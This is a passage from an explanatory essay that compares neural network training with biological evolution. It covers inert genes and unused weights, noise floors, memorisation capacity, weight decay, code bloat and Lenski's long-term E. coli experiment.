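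Mutation, in contrast, does change inert genes. In Grimmer's model, each weight receives the same amount of mutation in every generation, and only selection removes the resulting variance. Suppose mutation has a standard deviation of 0.01. In a very large population, the standard deviation of w₁ settles at about 0.1, where selection removes variation as fast as mutation adds it. Selection does not act on w₂, so its standard deviation grows from 0.2 to about 1 after 10,000 generations. Throughout, the population gives nearly the correct output on the tested input, but its members' outputs vary widely on the input with z = 1.

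The closest biological counterpart to batch noise is a changing environment. Grimmer gives the example of birds whose successive generations face different predators because they hatch in a desert, a swamp or a city. Each generation moves in a somewhat different direction, as a network does from batch to batch. But environmental change affects genes only through fitness, so it puts no direct pressure on a gene that is inert in all three places.

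The noise that reaches inert genes comes from mutation and genetic drift. Grimmer shows how the two are connected in an asexual population. A simulation that follows one lineage must repeatedly choose a random part of it to keep its variance from growing, and each choice shifts the average. For the variance to stay constant, these shifts must have the same variance as the mutations and occur in every direction, including those with no effect on fitness.

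Grimmer's main claim is that ordinary stochastic gradient descent becomes a faithful simulation of asexual evolution once a programmer adds this noise. Adam also needs a change to the way it averages past gradients. The claim supports the comparison between training and evolution, but developers don't add such noise in ordinary pretraining. Leaving it out makes little difference to weights with a strong gradient, but the comparison fails for inert weights, which have no other source of random movement.

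Another of Grimmer's examples is a maze in which fitness is the same throughout the corridors, drops to zero at the walls and rises beyond a single exit. A population that starts in a far corner spreads along the corridors by mutation, and members that hit the walls die. Eventually a few lineages reach the exit, and their descendants take over. A single network trained by gradient descent would stay in the corner because the gradient there is zero, and sampling different examples wouldn't help if the gradient were zero for all of them. Evolution can thus reach new abilities by moving through genotypes of equal fitness, which gradient descent can't do without a source of noise that changes the weights even where the gradient is zero.

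### A proof of equivalence

Selection among very small random mutations, as mentioned earlier, can amount on average to gradient descent. One simple proof relies on six conditions:

- Fitness is a fixed function of the genome and varies smoothly.
- The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are extremely small.
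- The population is a single parent that produces one exact copy and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent.
- No genes pass between lineages.

The fitter of the two offspring is more likely to become the next parent. When a mutation is tiny, its effect on fitness depends only on how far it moves along the fitness gradient. Mutations that differ only in having opposite sideways parts are equally likely to occur and equally likely to succeed, so the sideways parts cancel on average. The average step is therefore small and points straight up the gradient.

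A looser version of the argument replaces the last two conditions with a population of any size that keeps mixing its genes and never splits into separate species. Each mutation then either spreads to everyone or dies out. If mutations are too small to affect one another's chances of spreading, the ones that spread add up to a step along the gradient.

Natural selection doesn't fully meet any of the first four conditions. DNA consists of discrete letters, genomes gain and lose whole genes, and some mutations are far more common than others. Fitness also depends on what other organisms are doing, so it is not a fixed function. In a population with few males, for example, a gene for producing sons is an advantage, but the advantage disappears as the gene spreads.

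A deeper objection is that the proof's conditions nearly guarantee its conclusion. If mutations have no preferred direction, only the slope of fitness can give the average step a direction. The same would be true of almost any method that tries small random changes and tends to keep the better ones, so the result shows little about evolution in particular. The step size also differs. In plain gradient descent, it is the gradient times a constant that the developer sets, while in the proof it depends on how sharply the chance of success rises with fitness.

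Gradient descent and evolution also differ in their noise. Suppose two weights have gradients that match on every example but average to zero over the whole dataset. Batch noise would move both weights in the same direction. Random mutations would move them independently, and selection would not favor one combination over another because the average slope is zero for both.

Defenders of the proof can answer some of these objections. If the environment varied between generations, selection would push the two weights up or down together, much as batches do. Many training methods change the step size by rescaling the gradient, and engineers still call all of them gradient descent. The conditions are also meant to be approximations, and a simplified model can be useful if the conclusion doesn't depend on the details it leaves out. One such conclusion is that both processes follow the local slope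 without foresight.

The details of the noise matter a great deal for unused capacity, though. The proof is about the average step, which is zero in an inert direction, so any change there is due entirely to noise.

The average change can leave out large random changes, as the two-weight example shows. Suppose the parent has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, mutations have a standard deviation of 0.01 in each weight, and each offspring's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to its fitness. The average change per round is then about 0.000025 for w₁ and zero for w₂, as the proof predicts. At that rate, it takes roughly 4,000 rounds to match one gradient step of 0.1. Over those rounds, random changes typically move w₂ by about 0.45, nearly as much as its starting value, while the gradient step doesn't change w₂ at all.

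Smaller mutations don't improve the ratio, because covering the same distance then takes more rounds. Stronger selection or a larger population improves it, because both make selection more sensitive to small differences in fitness. Even then, the movement of w₂ doesn't fall all the way to zero, the way it does in gradient descent.

### Gradient descent as cumulative selection

Arthur counts training as a case of cumulative selection without requiring a gradient step to match a round of selection. His three conditions are that a system's features vary randomly, that some states persist longer than others, and that each state persists about as long as the states just before it.

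In a neural network, the features are the parameters, and each update changes them. When the loss is high, the gradients are large and the parameters change quickly. Near the best values, the gradients are small, so the network stays near them longer. A small learning rate keeps the parameters close to their previous values after each update.

Arthur uses the example of a single combination lock, in which nothing reproduces, to show how selection can work without a population. The lock has 23 letter wheels, and someone spins them at random, leaving each wheel alone once it shows the correct letter. At one try per second, the lock reaches the target phrase in about ten minutes, while spinning all the wheels every time would take about 10²⁵ years.

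The lock is an imperfect analogy for gradient descent because its wheels turn at random and the rule only decides which results to keep, whereas in gradient descent the rule determines the changes. Arthur's comparison of this bias to selective breeding is also imperfect, because a dog breeder chooses the parents but doesn't direct the mutations. Mutations still occur throughout the dog's genome, including in parts that don't affect any trait the breeder wants, whereas gradient descent changes only the weights that affect the loss.

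An inert gene meets Arthur's first condition, because mutation keeps changing it, but fails the second, because no version of it lasts longer than another on account of what it does. Arthur classifies genetic drift the same way and excludes it from cumulative selection. The weight w₂ in the example fails both conditions. While z is 0, plain gradient descent leaves it at its starting value, and all its possible values are equally good.

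## Where does spare capacity come from, and what limits it?

A genome gains and loses DNA as it evolves, while a network has all its weights before training starts. How much of this capacity stays unused depends on how much of a disadvantage an unused part is and on whether evolution or training can give it a function.

### Genomes grow, but networks don't

Gene duplication is one source of new DNA. When a body makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes line up and exchange segments. If they line up slightly wrong, one chromosome can end up with two copies of a gene and the other with none. At first the two copies are redundant, so one can change without harm as long as the other keeps working. The genes for the red and green pigments in the human eye arose this way from a single ancestral gene.

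A LessWrong post, *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution*, makes the same point about families of receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals. Its author argues in the comments that an extra gene copy often reduces fitness too little for selection to eliminate it, so it may still be there when a mutation makes it useful. This can bring long-term benefits without any foresight.

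The other main source is transposons, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. The most common one in humans, Alu, is about 300 letters long. It has more than a million copies, which take up about a tenth of the genome. Alu relies on another transposon's enzymes to copy it, because it doesn't encode its own. Transposons are the best-known selfish genetic elements, meaning that they can spread without benefiting their host.

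In ordinary pretraining, by contrast, a developer chooses the number of layers and neurons in advance, and gradient descent never adds a weight. Some experimental methods enlarge a network partway through training, but even then a weight can't copy itself.

### The price of DNA

Copying useless DNA is always some burden, and whether selection removes it depends on how large the burden is. Scientific American's *Three reasons why junk DNA makes evolutionary sense* instead claims that useless DNA survives because it isn't a burden.

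Biologists measure this burden in ATP, the molecule that powers most processes in a cell. In *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, Schavemaker and Lynch (2025) write the fitness of a cell with a new trait as 1 − C + s, where C is the trait's share of the cell's energy budget and s is its benefit. They calculate that building a cell of one cubic micrometre, roughly the size of the bacterium *E. coli*, takes about 27 billion ATP molecules. A cell with a thousand times the volume needs about 800 times as many, so a given piece of DNA takes up a much smaller share of its budget.

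Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, found that a gene generally takes a smaller share of the cell's energy budget as cells get larger. Making the protein takes more energy than copying the DNA, so a silent stretch of DNA uses less energy than an active gene of the same length. For a typical yeast gene, a duplicate that doubles the gene's output uses about 0.005% of the cell's energy budget. According to Schavemaker and Lynch, this is enough for selection to act against the duplicate, and the same holds for every other yeast gene. In the roundworm *C. elegans* and the small plant *Arabidopsis*, many genes can duplicate without selection acting against them.

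Other researchers dispute the ATP figures. *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose* puts the average energy needed to make an amino acid in *E. coli* at 0.28 ATP, while Lynch and his colleagues used 23.55. According to *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, the higher figure would require *E. coli* to use nearly four times as much energy as it actually does. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Lynch's method also counts the energy a cell could have obtained by burning the raw materials.

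The dispute has less effect on the share of a cell's ATP that a gene uses. Linking each amino acid into a protein takes another 4 ATP, which brings the total per amino acid to about 4.3 ATP on the critics' figures and about 27.5 on Lynch's. The whole cell uses roughly 5.8 billion ATP on the critics' figures and 27 billion on Lynch's, so the two shares differ by a factor of only about 1.4.

The critics' figures also allow a rough estimate of the energy needed to make silent DNA. They estimate that an average letter of RNA takes 7.5 ATP to make. If a letter of DNA takes about the same, *E. coli* uses about 15,000 ATP to make 1,000 base pairs (2,000 letters, counting both strands), or 2.6 millionths of its energy budget. In a cell with a thousand times the volume, the share would be about three billionths.

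Besides energy, DNA requires phosphorus and nitrogen, which can be scarce. *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* estimates how much of a plankton cell's supply an average gene takes. Extra DNA can also be dangerous, for example if a mutation in it disturbs a nearby gene. Lynch and Marinov describe the idea that this hazard is too weak to stop genomes from expanding passively in species with small effective populations.

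Brain tissue takes far more energy to maintain than DNA. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. If 1% of the brain were idle but still used its full share of energy, it would take 0.2% of the energy the body uses at rest. Even if this reduced the number of offspring by only a tenth as much, or 0.02%, the disadvantage would be much larger than that of carrying most stretches of silent DNA.

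A cell may make proteins it has no immediate use for, even though making them takes a lot of energy and material. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* found that, when *E. coli* grew on glucose in a simple medium, genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31% of its protein production. Correcting for redundant genes lowered the figure to about 22%. Some of these proteins may well be useful when the bacterium grows on other foods or is under stress.

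### When a cost is too small for selection

Motoo Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution, proposed in 1968, holds that most genetic changes that spread through a species make no difference to fitness and spread by drift. In the 1970s, Tomoko Ohta's nearly neutral theory extended this to slightly harmful changes, which drift can also spread if the population is small.

Kimura's formula gives the chance that a new mutation reaches fixation, meaning that it spreads to the whole population:

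u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here s is the fitness effect of carrying one copy of the mutation, and N is the effective population size, assumed in this version to equal the actual number of individuals. Each individual has two copies of every gene, so a new mutation starts as one copy among 2N. If s is close to zero, the formula gives u = 1/(2N), because every copy is equally likely to be the one whose descendants take over. For a useful mutation in a large population, it gives about 2s, the same as Haldane's result.

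An insertion of useless DNA that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 has s = −0.00001. By the rough estimate above, the energy used by about 4,000 silent base pairs in *E. coli* would lower fitness by this amount. In a population of 10,000, 4Ns is −0.4. The top of the fraction is about −0.00002 and the bottom is 1 − e^0.4, or −0.492, so u is about 0.000041, compared with 0.00005 for a neutral insertion.

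| Effective population size | 4Ns | Chance of fixation | Compared with a neutral insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.4 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% |
| 100,000 | −4 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 7% |
| 1,000,000 | −40 | 8.5 × 10⁻²³ | practically never |

In the small population, selection is nearly as ineffective at keeping useful changes. An insertion that raised fitness by the same amount would become fixed only about 21% more often than a neutral one.

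Slightly harmful insertions can add up to a lot of DNA. Suppose one in every 100 inherited genome copies has a new insertion of 1,000 base pairs with this effect on fitness. In a population of 10,000, about 0.8 insertions become fixed every 100 generations. After a million generations, the genome has gained about eight million base pairs, unless deletions removed some, while the population of a million has gained essentially none.

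The blog post *Selection As Noisy Channel*, by Fruit of Preterition, treats drift as noise that hides the effect of selection, with a noise floor where population size (N) times selective advantage (s) is about 1. In a single generation, drift usually changes a variant's frequency much more than selection does. In a population of a million, a variant at a frequency of one half with an advantage of 0.00001 rises by 0.0000025 through selection, while drift typically moves it by 0.0005, 200 times as much. But selection always pushes in the same direction, while drift's random steps partly cancel, so selection catches up after about 40,000 generations. This is well before drift alone would eliminate one of the variants, which would take on the order of a million generations. In a population of 10,000, selection would need about four million generations to catch up, and drift would usually have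 eliminated one of the variants long before then.

### Parameters are free during training

A standard training loss does not penalize a network for having more parameters. A developer may choose a smaller network because of the cost of memory and electricity, but makes that choice before training.

Weight decay is the closest thing in pretraining to a penalty on capacity. In plain gradient descent, it has the same effect as adding ½λw² to the loss for each weight w, where λ sets the strength of the decay. This term grows with the size of the weight and is zero when the weight is zero.

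Weight decay can also shrink useful weights, as the network with two weights shows. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 examples x is 1 and z is 0, that in the other x is 0 and z is 1, and that the correct output is always 2. Without decay, both weights would eventually reach 2. With λ = 0.1, w₁ settles at about 1.82 but w₂ at only 0.18, because w₂ helps so rarely that decay keeps it small. Reducing λ to 0.001 lets w₂ reach about 1.82. Adam rescales the gradients, so its numbers would differ, but under either method decay can suppress a weight whose benefit is too small.

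Unlike deleting DNA, weight decay doesn't save any resources. A weight that has shrunk to zero takes up the same memory as before, and an ordinary program still multiplies by it. Decay erases the weight's learned value but leaves the weight in the network.

### Code bloat

Genetic programming evolves computer programs. It starts with random programs, scores them on a task and lets the better ones reproduce, mostly by crossover, which replaces a random piece of one program with a random piece of another. Crossover can therefore copy code and make programs longer, much as DNA can multiply within a genome. The usual score depends only on a program's output, so length itself isn't penalized, just as the number of parameters isn't in ordinary neural network training.

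In genetic programming, programs often keep growing long after their scores have stopped improving, a problem known as code bloat. Much of the added code has no effect on the output. For example, a program can multiply an expression hundreds of instructions long by (x − x), which always gives zero.

One explanation is that inert code protects a program's offspring. Suppose 10 instructions are essential and crossover replaces one randomly chosen instruction. Half the offspring of a 20-instruction program then lose an essential instruction, compared with a tenth of the offspring of a 100-instruction program. If damaged offspring always fail, the longer program has 1.8 times as many successful offspring, even though it scores no better itself.

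This advantage depends on making one replacement per program, whatever its length. In most DNA mutation, each letter has its own small chance of changing, so adding inert DNA doesn't make the essential letters any safer. Extra inert DNA could offer some protection against transposons if the number of jumps per generation stayed the same, because more of the jumps would land in it.

Another explanation is that harmless deletions are smaller than harmless insertions. A stretch of five inert instructions can lose at most five before the deletion reaches essential code, but it can gain any number. The same should apply to DNA between two genes, where a large deletion can remove part of a gene but a large insertion may do no harm.

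Far more long programs than short ones solve a given problem, so random changes among equally good programs tend to produce longer ones. This alone may be enough to cause bloat. Crossover also produces many tiny programs that are too simple to score well, and the average length rises when selection discards them. These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies with the task and the kind of crossover.

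The usual remedies for bloat in evolved programs are a limit on length or a small penalty for each instruction. A neural network's size is limited from the start, so it can't bloat, however small the penalty on its weights. Genomes have no strict limit, but each added stretch of DNA slightly reduces fitness. In a small population that effect may be too weak for selection to act on, and the genome can then grow much as an evolved program does.

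### A noise floor in training

*selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution* argues that training, like evolution, has a noise floor. Selection can't reliably act on fitness differences below about 1/N, and stochastic gradient descent can't reliably act on loss differences smaller than its batch noise. Changes below the floor are effectively neutral, so the system drifts through them. The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of noise have very different sources and treats them as equivalent only as a first approximation.

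The parallel works well for weights that have a small effect on the loss. Suppose a weight's gradient averages 0.01 but varies between batches with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 steps, the average gradient adds up to 1 and the noise to about 10. After 10,000 steps both are about 100, and after that the average increasingly dominates. A short run would change this weight mostly at random, while a long one would improve it.

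But drift is equally strong for every gene in a population, whereas batch noise depends on the weight. If a second weight had only a hundredth of the effect on every example, its average gradient and its noise would both be a hundred times smaller. It would still take 10,000 steps for the accumulated average gradient to match the accumulated noise. In training, then, an effect's consistency across batches matters more than its size. In the extreme case, an inert weight has no effect on any example, so batch noise doesn't move it at all.

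Developers can also lower the floor by using larger batches or a smaller learning rate. In the earlier example where the correct output was 1.5 or 2.5, batch noise keeps w₁ fluctuating around 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.11 and add about 0.0066 to the average loss, compared with about 0.0006 at a learning rate of 0.01. Training programs commonly reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, but a species can't enlarge its population to make selection more precise.

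In evolution, the noise floor lets slightly harmful DNA accumulate. In training, an unused weight doesn't raise the ordinary loss, so it can persist without a noise floor. The floor there mainly hides small benefits, such as the gain from learning a fact that rarely comes up.

### Can a model always memorise more text?

Pretraining should arguably leave little capacity unused. After a model has learned grammar and common facts, it can still improve its predictions by learning rarer facts, and eventually the exact wording of individual pages. Even with no general skills left to learn, it could always use spare parameters to memorise more text.

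Testing this requires measuring how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Since every detail was random, they could calculate how many bits each biography contained. With their lists of possible values, the details came to about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

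Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the facts about roughly 3.8 million of these people. The limit held across different model sizes and designs, including ones without feedforward layers. With only 100 exposures to each fact, the basic design stored about 1 bit per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so a sequence contains 704. If a trained model's predictions allow a sequence to be compressed to 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. As the datasets grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

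Two experiments got lower results. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter for small models that had to memorise random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged.

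| Experiment | Stored material | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | about 3.6 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | about 0.78 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter | 2.00 or more |

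The differences partly reflect the material and the length of training, and the adapter figure is only a lower bound. The measure counts storage only when a training sequence takes fewer than 704 bits to encode. In one of the adapter experiments, unseen random sequences took 1,068 bits before training, because the underlying model expected ordinary text, and about 840 bits afterward. The adapter had clearly learned something about the data, but the measure counted no storage because no training sequence fell below 704 bits.

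By any of these measures, ordinary pretraining data contains far more information than a model can store. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. If each token contained one unpredictable bit, the text would contain about 500 times as much information as the model could store.

It is less clear how much of this is worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much higher estimate of about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in the database Wikidata. Both estimates depend on what counts as a fact and how often it appears in the training data.

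Memorising a passage also lowers the loss only if the passage, or something in it, comes up again. In a single pass through text without duplicates, a model therefore lowers its loss by learning facts and patterns that recur, not by remembering earlier pages word for word. Morris and colleagues trained models on increasing amounts of text without duplicates and found that memorisation of individual passages declined once the data exceeded the models' capacity, while general prediction improved. On the largest datasets, the models completed passages from the training text about as often as passages they had never seen, so memory for particular passages no longer explained their successes.

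A model can also fill its capacity with useless content. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special marker was added before the useful text, they stored half as much, because they learned which text to prioritise.

The argument is therefore right that a language model is unlikely to run out of things to learn, but it doesn't follow that every parameter gets used. Bits per parameter is an average, so it could be high even if some of the network's neurons were dead. A dead neuron has no gradient to reactivate it, so it stays idle however much text the model has left to learn.

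### Does longer training use up the spare capacity?

If longer training uses up a network's spare capacity, it should leave less room for later changes. Quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer digits to save memory, should do more harm because more of the digits matter. It should also be harder to add new behaviour through fine-tuning without damaging old abilities.

Even a network at its storage limit doesn't use the full precision of its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of well-trained models from 16 bits to 8 without reducing the knowledge they stored, but rounding to 4 bits reduced that knowledge from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 bits to 32 raised capacity by only about 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision evidently stored nothing. These results concern models at or near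 capacity, though, and don't show how sensitivity to rounding changes over a long pretraining run.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) gives more direct evidence. It describes "catastrophic overtraining", in which additional pretraining makes a model worse after fine-tuning. The effect appeared in several pretrained models of different sizes and designs, and simple disturbances of the weights also did more damage after longer pretraining. The paper's theory predicts the worst results when fine-tuning is very different from pretraining, in which case limiting changes to the weights may not prevent the damage. The paper also warns that training smaller models for longer, which are cheaper to run, is likely to make the problem worse.

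One would expect this if the spare capacity were running out, but it isn't proof. Longer training could also make the model's predictions depend on more exact weight values. The same change to a weight would then do more damage, even if plenty of other weights were inert. The paper leaves open how much the optimiser and the choice of pretraining text contribute.

One way to separate the explanations would be to fine-tune the model by training only an adapter. If the main problem were lack of room, the adapter's new weights should largely solve it. They wouldn't help much if the main problem were fragility, because the adapter would still change the signals that the old weights depend on.

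## What happens to a part that has fallen out of use?

Once selection no longer maintains a gene, mutation eventually disables it. An unused weight in a neural network receives no random changes, so what happens to it depends on the training rule.

### How quickly a disused gene breaks

If losing a gene makes no difference to fitness, the time it takes doesn't depend on the size of the population. Suppose N individuals each carry two copies of the gene, and each copy has a chance μ of mutating in a generation. The population then produces 2Nμ new mutations per generation. A neutral mutation has a chance of 1/(2N) of spreading to everyone, so neutral mutations become fixed at a rate of

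2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

A large population produces more mutations, but each one is less likely to take over, and the two effects cancel.

If a disabling mutation arises in a particular gene once per million generations, the chance that the gene still works after t generations is e^(−t/1,000,000). That chance falls to one half after about 693,000 generations, or 3.5 million years for a species with five-year generations.

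The calculation assumes that the mutation rate is constant and that nothing repairs the gene. It also leaves out the time a mutation takes to spread, which averages about 4N generations, or 40,000 in a population of 10,000.

An unused gene that lowers fitness disappears sooner, and how much sooner depends on population size. Suppose that disabling the gene raises fitness by one part in 100,000. By Kimura's formula, its half-life in a population of 10,000 is about 570,000 generations, not much shorter than if disabling it had no effect on fitness. In a population of a million, the half-life is only about 17,000 generations.

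### How quickly an unused weight fades

Without weight decay, a weight with zero gradient keeps its value for the rest of training. With decay, each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. At η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, typical values for a language model, the weight loses 0.003% of its size per step. It halves in about 23,100 steps and falls to 5% of its original size after 100,000.

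These figures assume a constant learning rate. If the rate falls steadily to zero over the 100,000 steps, about 22% of the weight remains. The figures also assume decoupled decay, in which the optimiser shrinks the weight separately from the gradient update. If the program adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, the weight no longer shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step.

The gradient of the loss must also be exactly zero. In plain gradient descent, an average pull of 0.001 from the loss can hold a weight at 0.01, because at that size decay pulls it toward zero with equal strength.

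Weight decay destroys less information than mutation because it shrinks all of an unused neuron's weights by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. After 100,000 steps, multiplying the weights by 20 would restore the neuron almost exactly. Once a gene has mutated in several places, its original sequence can't be recovered from the gene alone.

### Bacteria that eat only glucose

The best evidence on disuse in living things comes from an experiment the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. Twelve populations of *E. coli* live in flasks where glucose is the only food the original strain can use. Each day, the experimenters move 1% of each culture to fresh medium, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. The ability to live on other foods has therefore been almost useless to them for tens of thousands of generations.

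Such abilities might decline for two main reasons. One is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which mutations that help on glucose do harm on other foods. The other is mutation accumulation, in which neutral mutations damage unused genes. It became possible to test these explanations when several of the populations became mutators, with defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. Mutators adapt to glucose only slightly faster than the other populations, so they should lose unused abilities much faster only if mutation accumulation is the main cause.

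Vaughn Cooper ran this test as a doctoral student in Lenski's laboratory. In *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (2000), he tracked the bacteria's ability to use 93 substances over 20,000 generations. The range they could use shrank, but the decline was not statistically significantly worse in the three mutator populations than in the others. Most losses came early, when adaptation to glucose was fastest. Cooper concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy was the more important cause, and he and Lenski published the finding in *Nature* that year.

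The low mutation rate is another reason to doubt that drift caused the early losses. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, puts the original strain's rate at about one mutation per thousand genomes per generation. At that rate, at most about 20 neutral mutations would become fixed over 20,000 generations in a genome with more than 4,000 genes.

In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, Leiby and Marx (2014) questioned the earlier measurements, which used a dye to detect respiration in unshaken plates. When they repeated the dye test, it showed a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had become about 70% fitter. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the dye showed respiration but the bacteria didn't grow.

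They therefore measured growth itself, in shaken plates, and compared each strain with its ancestors. The table shows how many combinations of strain and food gave faster or slower growth. The figures for non-mutators at 20,000 generations and mutators at 50,000 come from subtracting one group's counts from the published totals.

| | Faster at 20,000 generations | Slower at 20,000 | Faster at 50,000 | Slower at 50,000 |
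|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |
| Non-mutators | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |

At 20,000 generations, both groups had gained more often than they had lost. By 50,000, the mutators had declined on most foods, while the non-mutators still did better than their ancestors more often than they did worse. Antagonistic pleiotropy doesn't readily explain such a large difference between the groups, so Leiby and Marx attribute most of the decline to mutation accumulation. The gains are more surprising because they had deliberately chosen foods on which the dye test had shown widespread losses. In his 2014 commentary, Cooper accepted that both causes had contributed and that the mutators' losses came from an absence of selection.

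Many of those losses were incomplete. In 61 cases, a mutator strain from generation 50,000 could not grow on a food at the usual 37°C, but in 35 of them it grew at 30°C. Mutations had probably made its proteins less stable, and unstable proteins hold their shape better at lower temperatures. Non-mutators grew at 30°C in only 6 of 23 such cases.

At least one ability, the use of the sugar ribose, disappeared because losing it was an advantage. All twelve populations lost this ability within 2,000 generations. A mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes made deletions there unusually common, at about 5 per 100,000 cells per generation. Mutation alone would still have removed the ability from only about 10% of cells by generation 2,000. But the deletions also raised fitness on glucose by 1 to 2%. With a 1% advantage and no competition from other mutations, cells without the genes would become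 the majority in roughly 500 generations.

### When the ability is unused but its genes are not

The flasks are also full of oxygen, so the bacteria haven't needed to grow without it since 1988. Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski, in *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity Despite Relaxed Selection in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, tested whether the bacteria still could. They first counted mutations in 345 genes that *E. coli* uses more when oxygen is absent and 227 that it uses more when oxygen is present. In mutator strains from generation 50,000, the first group had 836 mutations and the second 333, a significant difference even after allowing for the genes' lengths. Selection had evidently become weaker on the genes for life without oxygen.

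In one-day competitions in oxygen-free flasks, though, the evolved strains did at least as well as the ancestral strain, and some, including some mutators, did better. The tests left out three of the populations at 50,000 generations because their growth habits made the results unreliable.

Grant and colleagues suggest that growth with oxygen and growth without it use much of the same machinery, so selection for one maintains the other. They call this buttressing pleiotropy. It would also explain why the non-mutators did so well on foods they hadn't encountered for decades. The weights behind a latent ability are often protected in the same way.

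### Blind cavefish

Several populations of the Mexican tetra, a small river fish, live in caves and have lost their eyes. Biologists have disagreed about the cause since Darwin's time. Cooper lists three possibilities for cave animals in general. Eyes may be a disadvantage in the dark because they are prone to injury and infection, selection for other senses may have left fewer resources for eyes, or the genes for eyes may have accumulated damage. Losing the eyes would also save some of the energy that nerve tissue uses.

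Crosses between cave and surface fish give some evidence for selection. The cave versions of genes that affect eye size consistently make the eye smaller, while those that affect pigment cells act in both directions, as expected under drift. But random damage to an organ as complex as an eye would probably make it smaller far more often than larger, so a consistent direction doesn't rule out drift. Lenski's group can thaw the ancestors of its bacteria and compete them against their descendants, but the same experiment isn't possible with cavefish because nobody has a frozen sample of the fish that first entered the caves.

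### Overwriting

New training can overwrite an old skill. Suppose the earlier network, y = w₁x + w₂z, has learned w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5 from old data in which x and z are both 1 and the correct output is 2.5. The developer then switches to new data in which x is 1, z is 0 and the correct output is 1.

Training on the new data moves w₁ from 2 to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now gives 1.5 for the old input instead of 2.5. It has enough capacity for both kinds of data, since w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.5 would be right for both. Gradient descent would find those values if the batches mixed the two, but on the new data alone w₂ has no gradient.

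With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0003, w₁ covers half the distance to its new value in about 2,310 steps, ten times faster than decay would halve an unused weight. The speed and the damage both depend on the new data. If the correct output had been 2, w₁ would already have been right and the old skill would have survived. In a real network, turning off weight decay can separate the two processes, because it stops unused weights from fading but doesn't stop overwriting. With any decay, both would happen in the example, since w₂ falls out of use after the switch to the new data and then starts to fade.

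In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden (2025) objects to the usual term "catastrophic forgetting" because it suggests a gradual loss of unused knowledge. He prefers "destructive adaptation", since training on a new task actively destroys what the network had learned.

The closest parallel in evolution, though a loose one, is antagonistic pleiotropy, where a mutation that improves growth on glucose ruins growth on another food. Selection can act only after such a mutation occurs, while a gradient step adjusts every weight that affects the output. Organisms can also switch off an old trait without losing the genes behind it. Erden illustrates how much a switch can control with an experiment in which changes to the regulation of eye development made fruit flies grow eye-like structures on their wings. The wing cells had intact instructions for building an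 eye and needed only a signal to use them.

Erden offers an argument rather than an experiment, but the results from Lenski's bacteria are consistent with it. After 50,000 generations on glucose, the non-mutators had lost far less of their old abilities than we would expect if adaptation routinely overwrote them.

The standard remedy for overwriting is to keep mixing some old examples into the new data. Erden considers this impractical for a system that has to learn throughout its life, because the store of old examples would keep growing. Overwriting is less of a problem in pretraining than in fine-tuning, because developers usually shuffle the pretraining text so that most subjects keep coming up.

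### Can a lost trait return?

Dollo's law, named after the palaeontologist Louis Dollo, is the principle that evolution doesn't restore a complex structure in exactly its old form. According to *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*, the reasoning is that evolution would have to retrace the steps that produced the structure. *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy* stresses that the law is about probability and that no mechanism forbids a return.

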